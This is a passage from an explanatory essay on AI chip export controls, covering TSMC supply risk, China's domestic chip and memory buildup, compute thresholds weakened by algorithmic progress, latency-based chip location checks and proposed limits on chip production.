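Because nearly every advanced chip passes through TSMC, export controls can be enforced there, but a war, blockade or earthquake could also stop production. If TSMC's factories had shut down at the start of 2026, AI companies would have kept their roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. But once TSMC's customers had used up their unfinished chips, AI companies would have received very few of the 33 million they could expect to buy that year. Huawei would have been much less affected, because it now relies mainly on SMIC, and its share of new AI compute would have risen from a few per cent to a large fraction.

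Building factories in Arizona and Japan reduces this risk without giving up control over chip supply, since both places are under US or allied authority. But building them will take years, and packaging has to move as well.

Another objection is that controls encourage China to build its own supply chain, which would eventually make the controls useless. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI GPUs will fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. The sales Nvidia loses give Huawei and CXMT money and experience. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

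Beijing restricted H200 imports even after Washington allowed them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. China therefore seems determined to have its own supply whether or not the United States sells it chips, although earlier controls probably strengthened that determination. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that China's supply will stay small for several years. Supporters of controls can accept that the controls will work only for a limited time and still value a lead of several years.

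### Power for a few companies

Controls on compute may also strengthen the companies that already have most of it. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, warns that owners of essential infrastructure can influence which companies enter the market and which research questions anyone can pursue. These owners often invest in their own customers and compete with them.

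For example, the November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a local cloud company in Malaysia or Brazil, but generally not to send them to an American company's data centre there. The exception makes sense if American companies are less likely to divert chips, but it also gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft an advantage over local competitors. High costs would concentrate AI compute even without export controls, so the controls add to these companies' power but aren't its main source.

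### Thresholds that lose their meaning

Many AI rules apply only above a certain amount of compute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, uses a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 stayed below that threshold. If algorithmic progress continues to reduce the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 will take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in 2028.

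The same problem affects the limit on remote access. A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed can complete about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. Within two years, a Chinese company could use a cluster just below the limit to train a model that would take 10²⁶ operations today. Regulators can lower a threshold, but they would then have to deal with many more companies, most of them harmless.

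Export controls are less vulnerable to better algorithms than fixed thresholds are, because they aim at a relative advantage. If developers in two countries have the same algorithms, those with ten times as much compute can still train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Controls are much less effective at permanently keeping a particular dangerous ability out of reach.

### Tracking chips and limiting their number

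Chip tracking could make export controls easier to enforce. In one proposal, each chip contains a secret key and uses it to sign a reply to a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so the time *t* until the reply arrives sets a maximum distance:

$$d \leq \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in China. Delays in the network only make a chip look farther away than it is. The method doesn't give an exact address, but officials could use it to choose which of thousands of exported chips to inspect.

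Critics point out that a smuggler who extracted a chip's key could use it to respond to location checks from a computer in Singapore while the chip was elsewhere. A chip without an internet connection wouldn't respond at all, which should arouse suspicion but wouldn't show where it was. Buyers may also distrust chips that report their location to a foreign government. Nvidia argued in 2025 that chips shouldn't contain kill switches or backdoors, partly because attackers could exploit them. Checking a chip's location doesn't require a kill switch, but customers might not believe that the chip can only report its location.

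Location checks also don't reveal who is using a chip. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities to find that out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks, the US government can't know how Chinese companies use compute or how they get around existing rules. Identity checks would be useful even if officials never blocked anyone. But they would take cloud companies time and reduce their customers' privacy, and a determined company could evade them by renting through intermediaries.

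Some people who want to slow AI development would go further and have governments limit the total number of AI chips. Such a limit would be easiest to enforce at the stages of the supply chain with the fewest companies. Inspectors at TSMC, the three HBM makers and a few packaging plants could see the inputs to nearly all the world's AI chips. They wouldn't need to examine any company's software, as they would to enforce a limit on training runs.

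Inspectors would have difficulty counting chips precisely enough. TSMC needs only about 350 logic wafers, or roughly an hour and a half of production on its 5-nanometre lines, to make the 15,000 H100s that could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Normal variation in yield is far larger than that, so inspectors would have to track individual dies and finished chips instead of relying on wafer totals. Limits on much larger quantities, such as a cap on each country's yearly growth in compute, would be more practical.

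A production limit would also need China's agreement. If only TSMC and its customers had to observe it, Huawei could keep expanding. Today such a limit would miss only a few per cent of new AI compute. But Epoch AI calculates that if China's memory makers expand very quickly, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about as many as the world bought in 2025.
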